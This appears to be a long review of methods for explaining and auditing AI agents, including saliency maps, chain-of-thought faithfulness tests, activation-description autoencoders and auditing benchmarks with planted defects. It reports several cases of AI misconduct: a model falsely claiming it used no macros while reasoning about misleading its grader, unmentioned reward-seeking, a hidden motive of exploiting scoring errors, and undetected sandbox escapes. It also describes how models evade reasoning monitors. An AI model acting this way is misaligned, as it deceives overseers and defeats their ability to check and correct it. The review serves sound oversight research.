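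$$Q(s,a) = \sum_c Q_c(s,a)$$

Suppose a driving agent earns rewards for speeding up, changing lanes and keeping right. It might value a move to the left at 35 points, with 20 from speed, 12 from lane changes and 3 from keeping right. A bar chart of these numbers shows that speed contributes the most. The agent chooses its action by comparing the totals for each option, so the chart shows quantities that determine the decision.

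Septon and colleagues tested 127 people on a highway driving game and 159 on Pacman. Participants had to say which of two rewards, such as speed or keeping right, each agent prioritised. They saw either random states or states chosen by HIGHLIGHTS, with or without reward charts.

This time the per-decision explanation had the larger effect. Reward charts significantly improved people's answers in both games. HIGHLIGHTS helped only in Pacman, and only when people had no charts. Adding it to the charts made no significant difference overall, though it may have helped people compare rewards of similar size. For example, one driving agent earned 8 points for speeding up and 5 for changing lanes. People who saw charts for HIGHLIGHTS states ranked these two rewards correctly 55% of the time, compared with 44% for charts of random states, 26% for HIGHLIGHTS clips and 18% for random clips. The gap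 between 55% and 44% could be due to chance.

The tasks probably explain much of the contrast between the two experiments. Septon and colleagues concede that reward charts may have suited their task too well, since the charts almost display the answer. The format may also have affected the results, because people with charts saw still images while the others watched videos.

A chart for one decision can reveal much about the whole policy because the same rewards shape every decision. But it shows only the rewards that the designers defined. If a driving agent found a bug that registered a high speed while the car stood still, the chart would show a large bar for speed, and an overseer would see nothing wrong.

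### A bad reason behind normal behaviour

Clips of behaviour cannot expose a bad reason if the behaviour looks normal. Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2018) created such a case on purpose in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*. They added a row of "hint pixels" to the top of the screen in three Atari games, and used the pixels' brightness to encode the move an expert agent would make. One set of agents learned to copy the expert with these hints available. Control agents saw random values in the same pixels, so they had to learn from the game itself. All the agents scored at least as well as typical human players, and the researchers could not tell the two sets apart by watching them play.

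They then made saliency videos. For each frame, they blurred one small region at a time and measured how much the agent's output changed. If $\pi_u(I)$ is the list of scores from which the agent picks its move, and $I'$ is the frame with a region blurred, the importance of that region is

$$S = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\lVert \pi_u(I) - \pi_u(I') \rVert^2$$

Thirty-one students watched two agents play Breakout, first without the saliency maps and then with them. Without the maps, 35% thought the control agent had the more robust strategy, and 48% chose the agent that relied on the hints. With the maps, 58% chose the control agent and 26% chose the other. About two-thirds also identified the hint pixels as the main information used by the agent that relied on them.

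Viewing many per-decision explanations in a row therefore exposed a defect that watching the agents had not. This was easier because the agent could use the hint in every frame, so any clip was likely to show it. The highlighted pixels also had no role in the game, so they looked out of place, like the term "covid" in the paper recommender. By contrast, everything the maps highlighted in the experiment by Huber and colleagues was part of Pacman.

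The experiment has weaknesses too. Everyone saw the plain videos first, and no group watched them twice without maps, so some of the improvement might have come from a second viewing. Participants could also compare the defective agent with a sound one, which an overseer may not have.

Saliency videos also suggest explanations that are hard to verify. Greydanus and colleagues at first thought that their Pong agent was luring its opponent to one side before shooting to the other. The maps showed that as the ball approached, the agent's output depended mostly on its own paddle and hardly on the ball. The researchers concluded that the agent had learned a fixed sequence of moves that beat a predictable opponent. This is plausible, but *Exploratory Not Explanatory* (2019) found no established body of work on whether such maps usefully explain these agents. It proposes testing each inference by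 intervening in the game. For example, an overseer could scramble the hint pixels and see whether the agent plays much worse. According to *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025), most experiments with saliency maps have used Atari games, so there is little evidence from other settings.

### Agents that look alike in the important states

Two competent agents may rate the same states as important and act identically in them. In the four-state example, both might flee from the ghosts in states 3 and 4. Their summaries would then match, even if one agent wasted most of the game circling at empty junctions. In *I Don't Think So*, Amitai and Amir (2022) address this problem by choosing the states in which two agents disagree.

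The algorithm compares two agents. It lets one, the leader, play the game and checks which action the other would take in each state. When the second agent picks a different action, the algorithm lets it play on alone for a few steps and records where it ends up. The game then returns to the point of disagreement, and the leader continues. Afterwards the agents swap roles, because each one visits different parts of the game.

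To rank the disagreements, the algorithm rescales each agent's action values to lie between 0 and 1. The value of a state, $V(s)$, is the sum of the two agents' ratings of it. If $s_L$ and $s_D$ are the states that the leader and the other agent reach after the same number of steps, the importance of the disagreement is

$$|V(s_L) - V(s_D)|$$

Suppose the two agents rate the leader's final state at 0.9 and 0.8, and the other agent's final state at 0.4 and 0.3. The disagreement score is the difference between the summed ratings, $|1.7 - 0.7| = 1.0$. If the agents go around opposite sides of an obstacle and reach the same place, the score is zero.

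In the first experiment, 74 people compared agents playing Frogger, a game in which a frog crosses a road and a river. The best agent averaged 110,000 points, and the other two averaged 55,000 and 50,000. People who saw the agents' disagreements identified the better agent significantly more often than people who saw HIGHLIGHTS clips. This held for all three pairs, including the pair with similar scores ($p = 0.018$). Some people who saw HIGHLIGHTS clips thought the best agent was indecisive, probably because one clip showed it hopping back and forth between logs.

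The results were weaker when 45 people had to say how highway-driving agents differed in their priorities. The disagreement clips were significantly better in only one comparison, mainly because the HIGHLIGHTS clips of one agent all happened to show it in the same lane. The disagreement method also puts both agents on one screen, so some of its advantage may come from the layout. The evidence that the method helps people see which agent is better is stronger than the evidence that it helps them see what each agent is trying to achieve.

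Researchers compare language models in a similar way, but no such comparison reveals a defect that both models share. Amitai and Amir also rank disagreements by the agents' own ratings, so a harmful outcome that both agents rate highly may not appear on the list.

### Summaries in words and diagrams

More recent work replaces clips with text. For *SySLLM*, Admoni, Ben-Porat and Amir (2025) recorded 50 episodes of an agent in a simple grid world. A program translated each observation and action into English, and GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI language model, wrote ten summaries of the patterns in the text. The researchers kept one that was neither the most generic nor the most unusual. According to one summary, an agent with a narrow field of view moved forward until it met an obstacle and then turned, keeping to the right-hand wall.

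Six graduate students who worked on reinforcement learning watched about two minutes of video of each agent and wrote their own summaries. The model's summaries covered 81% of the experts' points, with partial matches counting as half. By the same measure, the experts agreed with 82% of the model's points. All three experts rejected the claim that an agent "frequently checks for walls". These figures measure agreement between observers, and the experts could not have confirmed a rare behaviour that was missing from their two minutes of video.

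In a further experiment, 192 people compared the text with HIGHLIGHTS-DIV clips. About three-quarters thought the text gave them a better understanding of the agent. But when they had to match a summary to the right agent out of three, their accuracy did not differ significantly between the two formats. For the agent with the narrow field of view, people who read the text were significantly more confident but not detectably more accurate.

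Several participants praised the text for explaining why the agent acted as it did, but the language model had no access to the agent's internals, so its reasons were guesses based on the record of behaviour. Unless the translation into English mentioned the hint pixels, the model would have missed them and might have described the agent as skilled at Breakout. Admoni and colleagues' method gives overseers a convenient description of behaviour, which readers can easily mistake for an explanation of its causes.

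Agents that work in teams are harder to summarise, because each one acts on what it can see and the order of events varies. *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Boggess, Kraus and Feng, 2026) summarises a team's strategy as a diagram of which tasks must come before others and which agents do them. For nine robots with seven search-and-rescue tasks, the diagram averaged 8 boxes, compared with 534 in an older method that charted each robot separately. Twenty people answered an average of 4.25 out of 6 questions correctly with the new summaries and 3.1 with the old ones.

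The diagram is compact partly because it covers one episode, while the older charts covered 100. In the search-and-rescue test, 100 episodes produced 100 different diagrams. Participants saw only the three most frequent plans, so they would probably not have seen a dangerous plan that the team followed once in 100 episodes.

Boggess and colleagues also generated answers to specific questions, such as why two robots did not complete a task. These answers separate conditions that must hold from those that may matter. In a second experiment, 21 people predicted the robots' behaviour significantly better with these answers than with an older method. Both experiments compared a new explanation with an older one of the same kind, so they don't show whether the summary or the specific answers would be more useful to an overseer.

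### What does not carry over to language-model agents

*Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes summaries as useful for visual tasks but unsuitable for other kinds of input, such as those of personal assistants. Text summaries partly overcome this limitation, and they should be easier to produce for a language-model agent because its trace is already mostly text. The methods for selecting important states are harder to apply to such an agent.

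The state of a language-model agent includes everything in its context, such as the applicant's file, earlier messages and the results of tool calls. Two applications almost never produce the same state, and the simple measures used to compare game screens have no obvious equivalent for these states. The agent's possible actions include every message it could write. A language model also usually has no action values, only probabilities for the next word, which measure how likely a word is rather than how good its consequences would be.

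Even if somebody added action values, the HIGHLIGHTS formula would not work well. An agent that can transfer money could always send it to the wrong account, so the gap between the best and worst actions would be large in every state, while the gap between the best and second-best actions would be close to zero in most states, because the second-best message is usually the best one with a word changed. Reward decomposition has a similar problem, since it needs an agent that learned a separate value for each reward.

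The bank could estimate the stakes of each step by restarting the agent from that step several times in a simulation and measuring how much the outcomes vary. With 50 steps and 20 restarts from each, summarising one application takes 1,000 extra runs. It would take less computation to list the actions that people consider important, such as moving money or rejecting an applicant, and show the steps around each one. This does not depend on the agent's own estimate of what matters, but it would still miss the repeated requests for documents unless somebody had listed them.

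A text summary of thousands of applications might reveal that pattern, but it might also describe one that doesn't exist. Admoni and colleagues suggest attaching examples from the agent's record to each pattern the language model reports. If a summary included the claim that the loan agent wears down self-employed applicants, the risk team could open the cited applications, count the requests, and compare them with those made to other applicants.

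## Tests of whether a per-decision explanation is faithful

When the risk team opens the applications behind a suspected pattern, it finds a reason for each decision. The loan agent might have written that it asked for a fourth bank statement because the third was illegible. That reason helps the team only if the illegible statement caused the request. Researchers have tested the faithfulness of both the reasoning that models write and the descriptions that a second model writes of a model's activations.

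### The hint test

In a hint test, a researcher asks a model the same multiple-choice question twice, the second time with a cue that points to one of the answers. The cue might be a leaked answer or a remark that the user believes the answer is C. If the model switches to the cued answer, the cue probably caused the switch, so a complete explanation of the decision should mention it. The researcher or another language model then checks whether the model's reasoning mentions the cue.

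*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) sets the test out formally. Let $\hat{y}$ be the model's answer to the plain question and $L_h$ the answer that the cue $h$ points to. With the cue present, the model writes the reasoning $c_h$ and gives the answer $\hat{y}_h$. Only questions on which the model switched to the cued answer count, so the score is

$$F = \Pr\left[c_h \text{ mentions } h \;\middle|\; \hat{y} \neq L_h,\ \hat{y}_h = L_h\right]$$

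The experiment with loan applications that differed only in religion was a test of this kind with a realistic cue.

*Lie to Me* (2026) cites a 2025 experiment on three reasoning models, which developers train to write at length before they answer. The reasoning of these models, QwQ-32b, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking and DeepSeek-R1, was substantially more faithful than that of comparable models without this training. The experiment covered only cues that invite a model to agree with the user, and only one set of exam questions. However, *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* (2026) cites a 2025 finding by Chen and colleagues that models often rely on leaked answers or users' beliefs without mentioning them. *Lie to Me* also cites evidence that unfaithful reasoning is common when nobody has planted a cue.

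A low score can make explanations look less faithful than they are, because language models sometimes change their answers by chance. Suppose a model switches to the cued answer on 10% of questions when the cue is present, and on 2% when a researcher repeats the question without it. About a fifth of the switches are then accidental, and even a model that reported every influence would score only about 80%.

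*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* also argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. For example, a hint might lead a model to consider answer C first, and the model might then find good arguments for C and report them accurately. This defence doesn't help the bank much, because its risk team needs to know if a sentence about religion led the model to look for reasons to reject an applicant, even if those reasons were sound.

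A high score also covers only the cues the tester chose. A model's explanations may always disclose the use of a leaked answer but still omit that the broker who submitted a loan file influenced the decision.

### Reasoning that the answer depends on

The hint test looks for causes that the reasoning leaves out. A tester can also check whether the stated reasons had any effect. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) altered a model's reasoning, for example by adding a mistake, and recorded whether the answer changed. With the loan model, a tester could change the debt ratio in half-finished reasoning from 48% to 18% and let the model continue. If the model still rejected the applicant, the ratio in its reasoning probably did not determine the decision.

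Lanham and colleagues found that models relied heavily on their written reasoning in some tasks and mostly ignored it in others. On most of the tasks, larger and more capable models produced less faithful reasoning. One likely cause is that capable models have less need to write anything down. A model that cannot do a long calculation in one pass has to write out intermediate results, so its answer depends on text that a monitor can read. If the model can reach the answer without writing, the text may be a justification added afterwards, which can contain any plausible argument.

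Results from the MonitorBench benchmark fit this account, according to *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026). Monitors had more difficulty when a planted cue mainly affected the final answer than when an extra condition shaped the steps leading to it. If someone told the loan model to charge self-employed applicants two points more, the increase would probably appear in its interest calculation. A slight preference that only tips a borderline case would be easier to leave out.

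### How far overseers can monitor reasoning in 2026

An overseer may not need a complete account of a decision if the reasoning contains enough evidence to reveal misbehaviour. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests leading models before release, calls this broader property monitorability. Its *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as the degree to which people can use a system's actions, outputs and other evidence to tell what it is doing and whether it is working as intended. The monitor is usually an AI agent that reviews the actions and written reasoning of another, according to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026).

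*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) described monitoring written reasoning as promising but imperfect, and warned that it might be fragile. Monitoring depends on two limitations of current models: they need to write down their reasoning on hard tasks, and they have little control over what they write. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* reported that leading reasoning models had little of this control.

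Both limitations have since weakened. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, report that many of the properties AISI tracks are deteriorating, some faster than they expected. A Chinese news report, *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (凤凰网科技, 2026), gives AISI's figures. Without writing any working, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, up from about six minutes for earlier models. Recent models were also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when researchers told them to, but they still struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. AISI has no figures for how often models leave content out without being told to.

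Leading models probably no longer need written reasoning to make a loan recommendation. A loan officer also needs only a few minutes to review a file, although time spent on competition mathematics isn't directly comparable to time spent on loan review. A paragraph of reasons from one of these models is therefore more likely to be a justification than a record of necessary steps. An agent that has to compare dozens of documents depends more on its own notes, so those notes should be better evidence of how it reached its decision.

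Ordinary progress makes the problem worse. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that models did more without written reasoning when their base model, before fine-tuning, was better at predicting text. It also found that reinforcement learning and training on text from other models could increase models' control over their written reasoning. OpenAI calls its measures of these two abilities imperfect proxies, but expects more intelligent models to be harder to monitor through their reasoning. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collects further evidence for the link with text prediction. Some newer designs carry out intermediate steps as lists of numbers instead of words, which leaves a monitor nothing to read.

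If written reasoning becomes less informative, monitors will have to rely more on models' actions. AISI tested such a monitor by having models try to escape from a sandbox, an environment that limits what they can access. In the most weakly protected sandbox, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards off escaped without triggering an alarm in 45% of its attempts, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. It refused to try in 64% of runs, so undetected escapes made up about 16% of all runs. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated actions.

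Developers may be able to reverse some of the decline. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, describe an extra stage of training that rewards reasoning for being informative about the model's own output. Their measure is mutual information, which for reasoning $C$ and output $Y$ is

$$I(C;Y) = H(Y) - H(Y \mid C)$$

where $H$ is uncertainty. The reward is high when reading the reasoning makes the output much easier to predict. It doesn't use a monitor's verdicts, which matters because models trained against a monitor can learn to write reasoning that evades it. The method improved monitorability in three models whose reasoning earlier training had made less informative. In ordinary models, it helped monitors predict unsafe responses.

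This reward does not guarantee that the reasoning contains the real cause. "The debt ratio is too high" predicts a rejection very well, even if the applicant's religion was the deciding factor. The method should be more useful for warning a monitor about what a model will do than for showing why.

### Describing activations in words

Descriptions of a model's activations might reveal a reason that the model leaves out of its text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' system, a natural language autoencoder, uses three copies of the language model under study.

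The first copy stays fixed and processes text as usual. The researchers record its activation $h$ at one layer and one token, which is a word or part of a word. The second copy, the verbaliser, receives this activation in its prompt, in the place where a word would normally go, and writes a few short passages describing it. The third copy, the reconstructor, reads only that description and produces its own list of numbers, $\hat{h}$. Training reduces the average squared distance between the two lists:

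$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert^2$$

The reconstructor learns directly from its errors. The verbaliser learns by reinforcement learning, writing several descriptions of each activation and earning more reward for those that lead to smaller errors. The usual measure of success is the fraction of variance explained,

$$\mathrm{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathcal{L}}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \bar{h} \rVert^2}$$

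where $\bar{h}$ is the average activation. A system that always guessed the average would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. The systems in the paper reached 0.6 to 0.8.

This objective doesn't require the description to be readable or true, so the two copies could develop a private code. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore started by training both copies on summaries that Claude Opus 4.5 wrote of the text before each activation. They then penalised the verbaliser for drifting too far from the style of those summaries. To check for a private code, they paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their points and translated them into French. Reconstruction became only slightly worse, so the meaning of the words seems to carry most of the information.

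### What the descriptions found in audits

During the audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the model misreported a tool's result. A user asked for a calculation whose answer was 491 and told the model to run code. The researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 and did not mention the conflict. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out 491 before calling the tool and then relied on that earlier answer. References to deception appeared only at the token where the model gave its answer, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues concluded that it had registered the discrepancy but not planned to deceive. A separate method, which traces how entries in a feature dictionary influence the output, also suggested that the model had relied on its earlier answer.

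They also looked at more cases of replies in the wrong language, the fault that had led them to find bad training data. In five conversations, each switching to a different language, the descriptions mentioned that language well before the model wrote in it and seldom mentioned other foreign languages.

An audit of another model, Claude Mythos Preview, found a clearer example of a bad reason. The model had instructions to complete a task without macros, but it used one and added a line of code to claim that it had not. According to the descriptions, the model was reasoning about how to mislead whoever graded the task, but none of this reasoning appeared in its written output.

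Activation descriptions also helped an investigator agent, an AI that questions and inspects another model to find hidden behaviour. The target was a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that researchers had trained to exploit known errors in the program that scored its answers, for example by adding chocolate to recipes, and to hide this. To succeed, the agent had to discover that a single motive lay behind the odd behaviour. Anthropic reports that agents with activation descriptions succeeded 12% to 15% of the time without access to the target's training data. Agents without them succeeded less than 3% of the time, even with other tools for looking inside the model.

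In a typical successful run, the agent got the model to do something odd, such as putting chocolate in a recipe, then read descriptions from that response and found references to known scoring errors. An explanation of one decision can therefore reveal a motive that affects many other decisions. But the agents failed at least 85% of the time, and descriptions did not significantly increase the number of odd behaviours they found. The result also depended on the layer used, since descriptions from a later layer mentioned individual behaviours but not the motive.

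Invented details limit how much an overseer can trust any single sentence of a description. In one example, the text was about Korean historical records, and the description named a specific chronicle that the text did not mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims were more reliable if they recurred in the descriptions of nearby tokens. The rate of false claims stayed roughly constant during training, although reconstruction improved.

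### Asking questions about an activation

An activation oracle answers a specific question, such as "Is the model aware that this is a test?", whereas a natural language autoencoder writes an open description. Researchers build an oracle by fine-tuning a language model to accept another model's activations as part of its input. *Activation Oracles* combines three kinds of training task: answering questions with known answers about conversations, classification, and predicting the text around an activation. The oracle then has to answer questions about models and behaviour that were not in its training data. In one demonstration, researchers trained a model to hint at a secret word, "tree", without using it. The oracle identified both the game and the word.

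This suits an overseer who already has a suspicion. A loan officer could ask whether the model had registered the applicant's religion, instead of hoping a description would mention it. But the question itself suggests an answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained some oracles and found that simple rewording could move scores by 10% in either direction. When they asked one oracle about a reply on bypassing electronic locks, it invented an explanation about memorable brand names. They used a minimal training method, so better oracles may be less prone to this.

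An oracle can also answer correctly without detecting anything hidden. It may reconstruct the surrounding text from the activation and then answer from that text, as any reader could, a problem called text inversion. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) notes that this makes oracles hard to evaluate. It proposes better training conversations, text that the studied model wrote, and activations from several layers and tokens at once, but predicts that most future gains will come from a better basic training task.

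### Can a description identify an activation without explaining it?

Two papers from autumn 2026 argue that accurate reconstruction is poor evidence of a faithful explanation. Kristina Šekrst and Barbara Geld make the philosophical case in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, where they distinguish the words that identify an activation from the words that describe its role.

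A description for the loan model might read, "End of a credit assessment with high debt; the model is rejecting her because of her faith." The words about the credit assessment already narrow down which activation the reconstructor should rebuild. The claim about faith affects the score only by changing the reconstructed numbers, so a false claim that produced the same numbers would score just as well.

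Kevin Denamganaï tested a similar prediction in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, using a public autoencoder for the small model Qwen2.5-7B. Denamganaï passed competing descriptions through the reconstructor and checked which reconstruction was closest to the real activation. The original description produced a closer match than descriptions of other conversations in all 320 comparisons. When compared with versions of itself in which one claim had been made false, it produced the closer match only 60.2% of the time. Guessing would give 50%, and the 95% confidence interval runs from 47% to 73%.

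In one conversation, the false version only replaced "trademark" with "copyright". Changes like this increased the reconstruction error, measured as an angle between lists of numbers, by an average of 0.06 degrees. Light rewording that kept every claim true increased it by 1.78 degrees, and a description of another conversation increased it by 23.86 degrees. The reconstructor was therefore more sensitive to harmless changes in wording than to a false claim.

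The experiment covers one autoencoder, and its main comparison uses only 35 conversations. It also assumes that the original descriptions were true, and tests only claims about the conversation, which anyone could check by reading it. Claims about a model's plans or motives might be easier or harder to verify. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had themselves found a weak signal of truth, since deleting true claims from descriptions harmed reconstruction more than deleting false ones.

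Other experiments show that descriptions contain information that is not in the text. In *Selecting the Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders*, Torrielli, Barmina and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three copies of each of four models, one to conceal the word "moon", one "ship" and one "snow". They gave the copies identical prompts that contained none of these words. The descriptions mentioned the copy's own word at 12% to 25% of the tokens, and another copy's word at no more than 2.8%. Text inversion can't explain this difference, because all the copies received the same text.

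Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, found a similar result when they asked the small model Qwen3-8B to infer a blogger's age, a book's historical period or an essay writer's native language. The model was nearly always more accurate when it read descriptions of its own activations than when it read the text itself.

These results show that an activation contains certain information, but not that the information affected the decision. A loan model's activations could encode an applicant's religion even if religion has no effect on the decision. To establish an effect, researchers have to change that information and see whether the output changes.

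Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran what amounts to a hint test. A user asked Claude Opus 4.6 for an odd number, while hidden instructions indicated that even numbers would earn a reward. The model usually gave an even number and never mentioned the reward, but the descriptions of its activations mentioned it. The researchers then replaced the reward in the descriptions with a penalty and used the reconstructor to turn that edit into a change in the model's activations. After this change, the model gave odd numbers much more often.

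Šekrst and Geld accept that the edited state influenced the answer, but argue that this does not show the state is a belief about rewards. The influence may be enough for an overseer, since it shows that the model ignored the user's request because of a reward it never mentioned. The experiment's fragility is a bigger concern. Small changes to the prompt altered the model's behaviour, and the researchers could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public service.

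A more direct test of whether descriptions reveal causes had disappointing results. Bazzani and Mossing showed Qwen3-8B a series of 30 exam questions with the correct answer marked, followed by one with a wrong answer marked. When the model got the last question wrong, they removed the misleading mark and reran the model to see whether the mark had caused the error. A language model then tried to identify the cause from an activation description alone. The language model's performance improved early in the autoencoder's training, but neither longer training nor a better design raised it further. Bazzani and Mossing also cite a study by Karvonen and colleagues, in which activation descriptions and several related methods were no more useful than the transcript alone for predicting whether an edit to the prompt would change a model's behaviour.

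An activation may contain little information about what the model would have done in other circumstances. If so, the bank cannot learn from any description of the activation whether an applicant would have received the loan without the sentence about religion. The bank would have to remove the sentence and run the model again.

### Proposed improvements

Bazzani and Mossing changed the design so that the verbaliser receives activations from 28 layers instead of one, along with a weighted average of activations from earlier tokens. They also added a short final stage of training in which a language model rewards claims that the text supports and penalises false ones. This feedback made checkable claims substantially more accurate, but using it throughout training made the descriptions vague. The new version did better on most of their tests.

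Every test score rose during the first 100 training steps. Some, including scores for mentioning the technique behind a mathematical answer, then fell even as reconstruction kept improving. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that training may replace information useful to an auditor with details more useful for rebuilding the activation. A developer that judged its autoencoder only by reconstruction might therefore train it for too long.

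Denamganaï suggests adding false alternatives to the training, so that a description has to rule them out. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) also questions what a reconstruction score indicates about individual claims, but proposes training the studied model so that others can decode its activations more reliably. Šekrst and Geld would keep the method but change how its results are reported. They want reports to separate claims about what an activation does from the words that identify it, and to mark those claims as hypotheses until someone has tested them by intervention. They would use the known rate of false claims about the text as a minimum estimate of the error rate for claims that nobody can check.

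### Choosing which tokens to read

Each description covers one token, and a long response contains thousands, so someone has to choose which tokens to describe. The system that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues built writes about 500 tokens for each activation. If a loan file and its assessment came to 2,000 tokens, describing all of them would produce a million tokens of text, and a portfolio of 100,000 such files would produce 100 billion.

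Explaining a random sample of tokens can miss the relevant passage. In a test of whether Claude Opus 4.6 would resort to blackmail, the model sometimes wrote that it suspected a test. Descriptions of 50 random tokens from each response detected this suspicion less often than reading the text did. If the relevant passage takes up 1% of a response, 50 random tokens will miss it 61% of the time. Descriptions of tokens right next to the written suspicion did not mention it either, so an auditor who looks in nearly the right place can still miss it.

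Torrielli and colleagues studied how to choose which tokens' descriptions to read, using 4.7 million descriptions from four models. They counted an audit as successful if at least one description concerned the threat, such as an instruction that an attacker had inserted into a document. A simple program chose 5% of the tokens using only their position and the part of the conversation they were in, such as the user's message or the markers before the reply. For inserted instructions, reading the descriptions of these tokens succeeded 99.5% as often as reading every description, compared with 76.1% for random choice. For concealed words, the figures were 95.8% and 59.4%.

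The program did worse on conversations in which a model lied, where it succeeded 81.3% as often as a full reading. Only 1% to 2% of the tokens in those conversations had a relevant description, and the evidence was spread over the whole exchange. The transcripts were short, typically 74 to 264 tokens, so the results may not hold for an agent that works for hours.

The researchers needed labelled examples of the threat to train the program, and the best tokens to examine differed between threats. Tokens where the model was uncertain about the next word were less likely than others to reveal an inserted instruction, but more likely to reveal a concealed word. An auditor searching for an unknown defect has no labelled examples and can't know which tokens to examine.

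An explanation can cover more text by describing the average of the activations over a stretch of tokens. Bazzani and Mossing found that averaging helped reveal when a model had made up a fact, because the signs of fabrication were present throughout the false passage. But it made a concealed word harder to find, because the word showed up mainly at the start of the reply. The best number of tokens to average therefore depends on the defect, as does the choice of tokens.

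An auditor can also combine per-decision explanations into a global summary by looking for patterns across many cases. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest using agents to search, group and summarise the descriptions. Because individual descriptions contain made-up details, the useful evidence is a difference between groups. If descriptions mentioned religion in 6% of rejected loan files and 2% of otherwise similar approved ones, a constant rate of made-up details could not explain the gap. The risk team would then know which factor to remove when rerunning the files, but it would need hundreds of files to see the difference.

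## Auditing games and benchmarks with planted defects

A risk team that compares hundreds of activation descriptions may find that its loan model responds to religion. If the team finds nothing, either the model is sound or the search failed, and nobody can tell which without a complete list of the model's defects. Nobody has such a list for a real model, so nobody can calculate what share of its defects a method finds.

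Researchers can test an auditing method by planting a defect themselves. In an auditing game, one team trains a model to have a known defect, and another team, which doesn't know what it is, tries to find it. The second team's success rate over repeated attempts measures how well its method finds that defect. Researchers call the defective model a model organism, after the animals that biologists study in place of people. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* points out that this approach is limited because the only ground truth for a hidden objective is the one that somebody planted, and a production model won't have one.

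*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that in the first auditing game with a language model, in 2025, three of four human teams found the model's hidden objective, which was to exploit errors in how its answers were scored.

### Agents that can play the same game many times

Human auditors can play each game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. An investigator agent can start every run from the same state, so researchers can run it many times with and without a tool and compare the results. Anthropic built three auditing agents in 2025 and tested them on models with planted defects.

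The first agent investigated freely, using chat, a search of the training data and tools for looking inside the model. It played the game that the human teams had played, and found the hidden objective in 13% of runs under realistic conditions. It often fixed on an early hypothesis. When Anthropic ran many copies in parallel and pooled their findings, the success rate rose to 42%. Four independent attempts would do about as well if somebody recognised the right answer whenever it appeared, since

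$$1-(1-0.13)^4 \approx 0.43$$

Another agent built tests for a behaviour that a researcher had already named. In 88% of runs, its tests distinguished models with the behaviour from models without it. The remaining agent held hundreds of conversations with a model and looked for anything concerning. It found seven of ten planted behaviours but also produced many transcripts that a person had to review.

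These figures come from different games, so they are only roughly comparable. They do fit the difference between the oversight tasks, since measuring a named defect is easier than discovering a hidden one. Anthropic also used the hidden-objective game to develop its investigator, which may have raised that agent's score. The agents sometimes lost track of long investigations in ways that people would not, so their results are weak evidence about which tools would help human auditors.

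### How AuditBench works

Finding one hidden objective is weak evidence that an auditing method can find other defects. AuditBench therefore includes 14 planted behaviours across 56 models. Each model starts from Meta's Llama 3.3 70B Instruct and plays a fictional assistant called PRISM-4. Some behaviours, such as flattery, appear in almost every reply, while others appear only under certain conditions. For example, one model favours Russia's interests only in policy discussions, and another hides messages about AI welfare in its output when the context suggests that it is generating training data.

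Sheshadri and colleagues planted each behaviour in two ways. Half of the models learned it from 6,000 conversations, 3,000 of which demonstrated the behaviour. The other half learned it from 40,000 invented documents about tests in which PRISM-4 had shown the behaviour.

Many of these models confessed when asked about their behaviour, so the researchers also trained them not to. The milder method used conversations from which a language model had removed the confessions. The stricter method also used the original confessions, as examples of what to avoid. In the first release, Sheshadri and colleagues found that document-trained models confessed on about 51% of test prompts before this training and about 2% after the stricter version. For conversation-trained models, the rate fell from about 9% to 1%. Combining the two ways of planting a behaviour with the two ways of preventing confession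 gives four models for each behaviour.

The auditor was an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. It could always chat with the target, and in most settings it had one other tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it had to make ten guesses about the planted behaviour. A run succeeded if another language model judged at least one of the guesses to be right.

The agent investigated each model 16 times in each of 13 settings, which gives 896 runs per setting, but those runs cover only 14 behaviours. If a tool helped the agent find one behaviour every time instead of never, the average would rise by seven percentage points, even if the tool made no difference to the other 13 behaviours.

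### What the tools return

Three of the tools describe the model's activation at a single position in a text. One gives the agent entries from a feature dictionary, another gives answers from an activation oracle, and the third, called the logit lens, gives the words that the model's middle layers seem to predict. All three use 50 general prompts that the researchers chose in advance. Each reading covers one activation, but the agent sees many and can look for a common theme.

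Most of the other tools return the target's outputs. Prefilling makes the target begin its reply with certain words, user sampling makes it write the user's message, and text completion makes it continue raw text. The agent writes each prompt itself in the basic versions, while in the automated versions another language model writes 20 or 100 varied prompts and the agent receives all the results together. Two steering tools also return outputs, but they require access to the model's internals because they change the target's activations. They show its normal and altered replies side by side.

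Petri, an automated auditing tool, is the only one that returns summaries. It holds test conversations with the target, and a language model scores each one. The agent can read summaries of the 50 conversations with the highest scores for concerning or bizarre behaviour, and can open the full transcripts.

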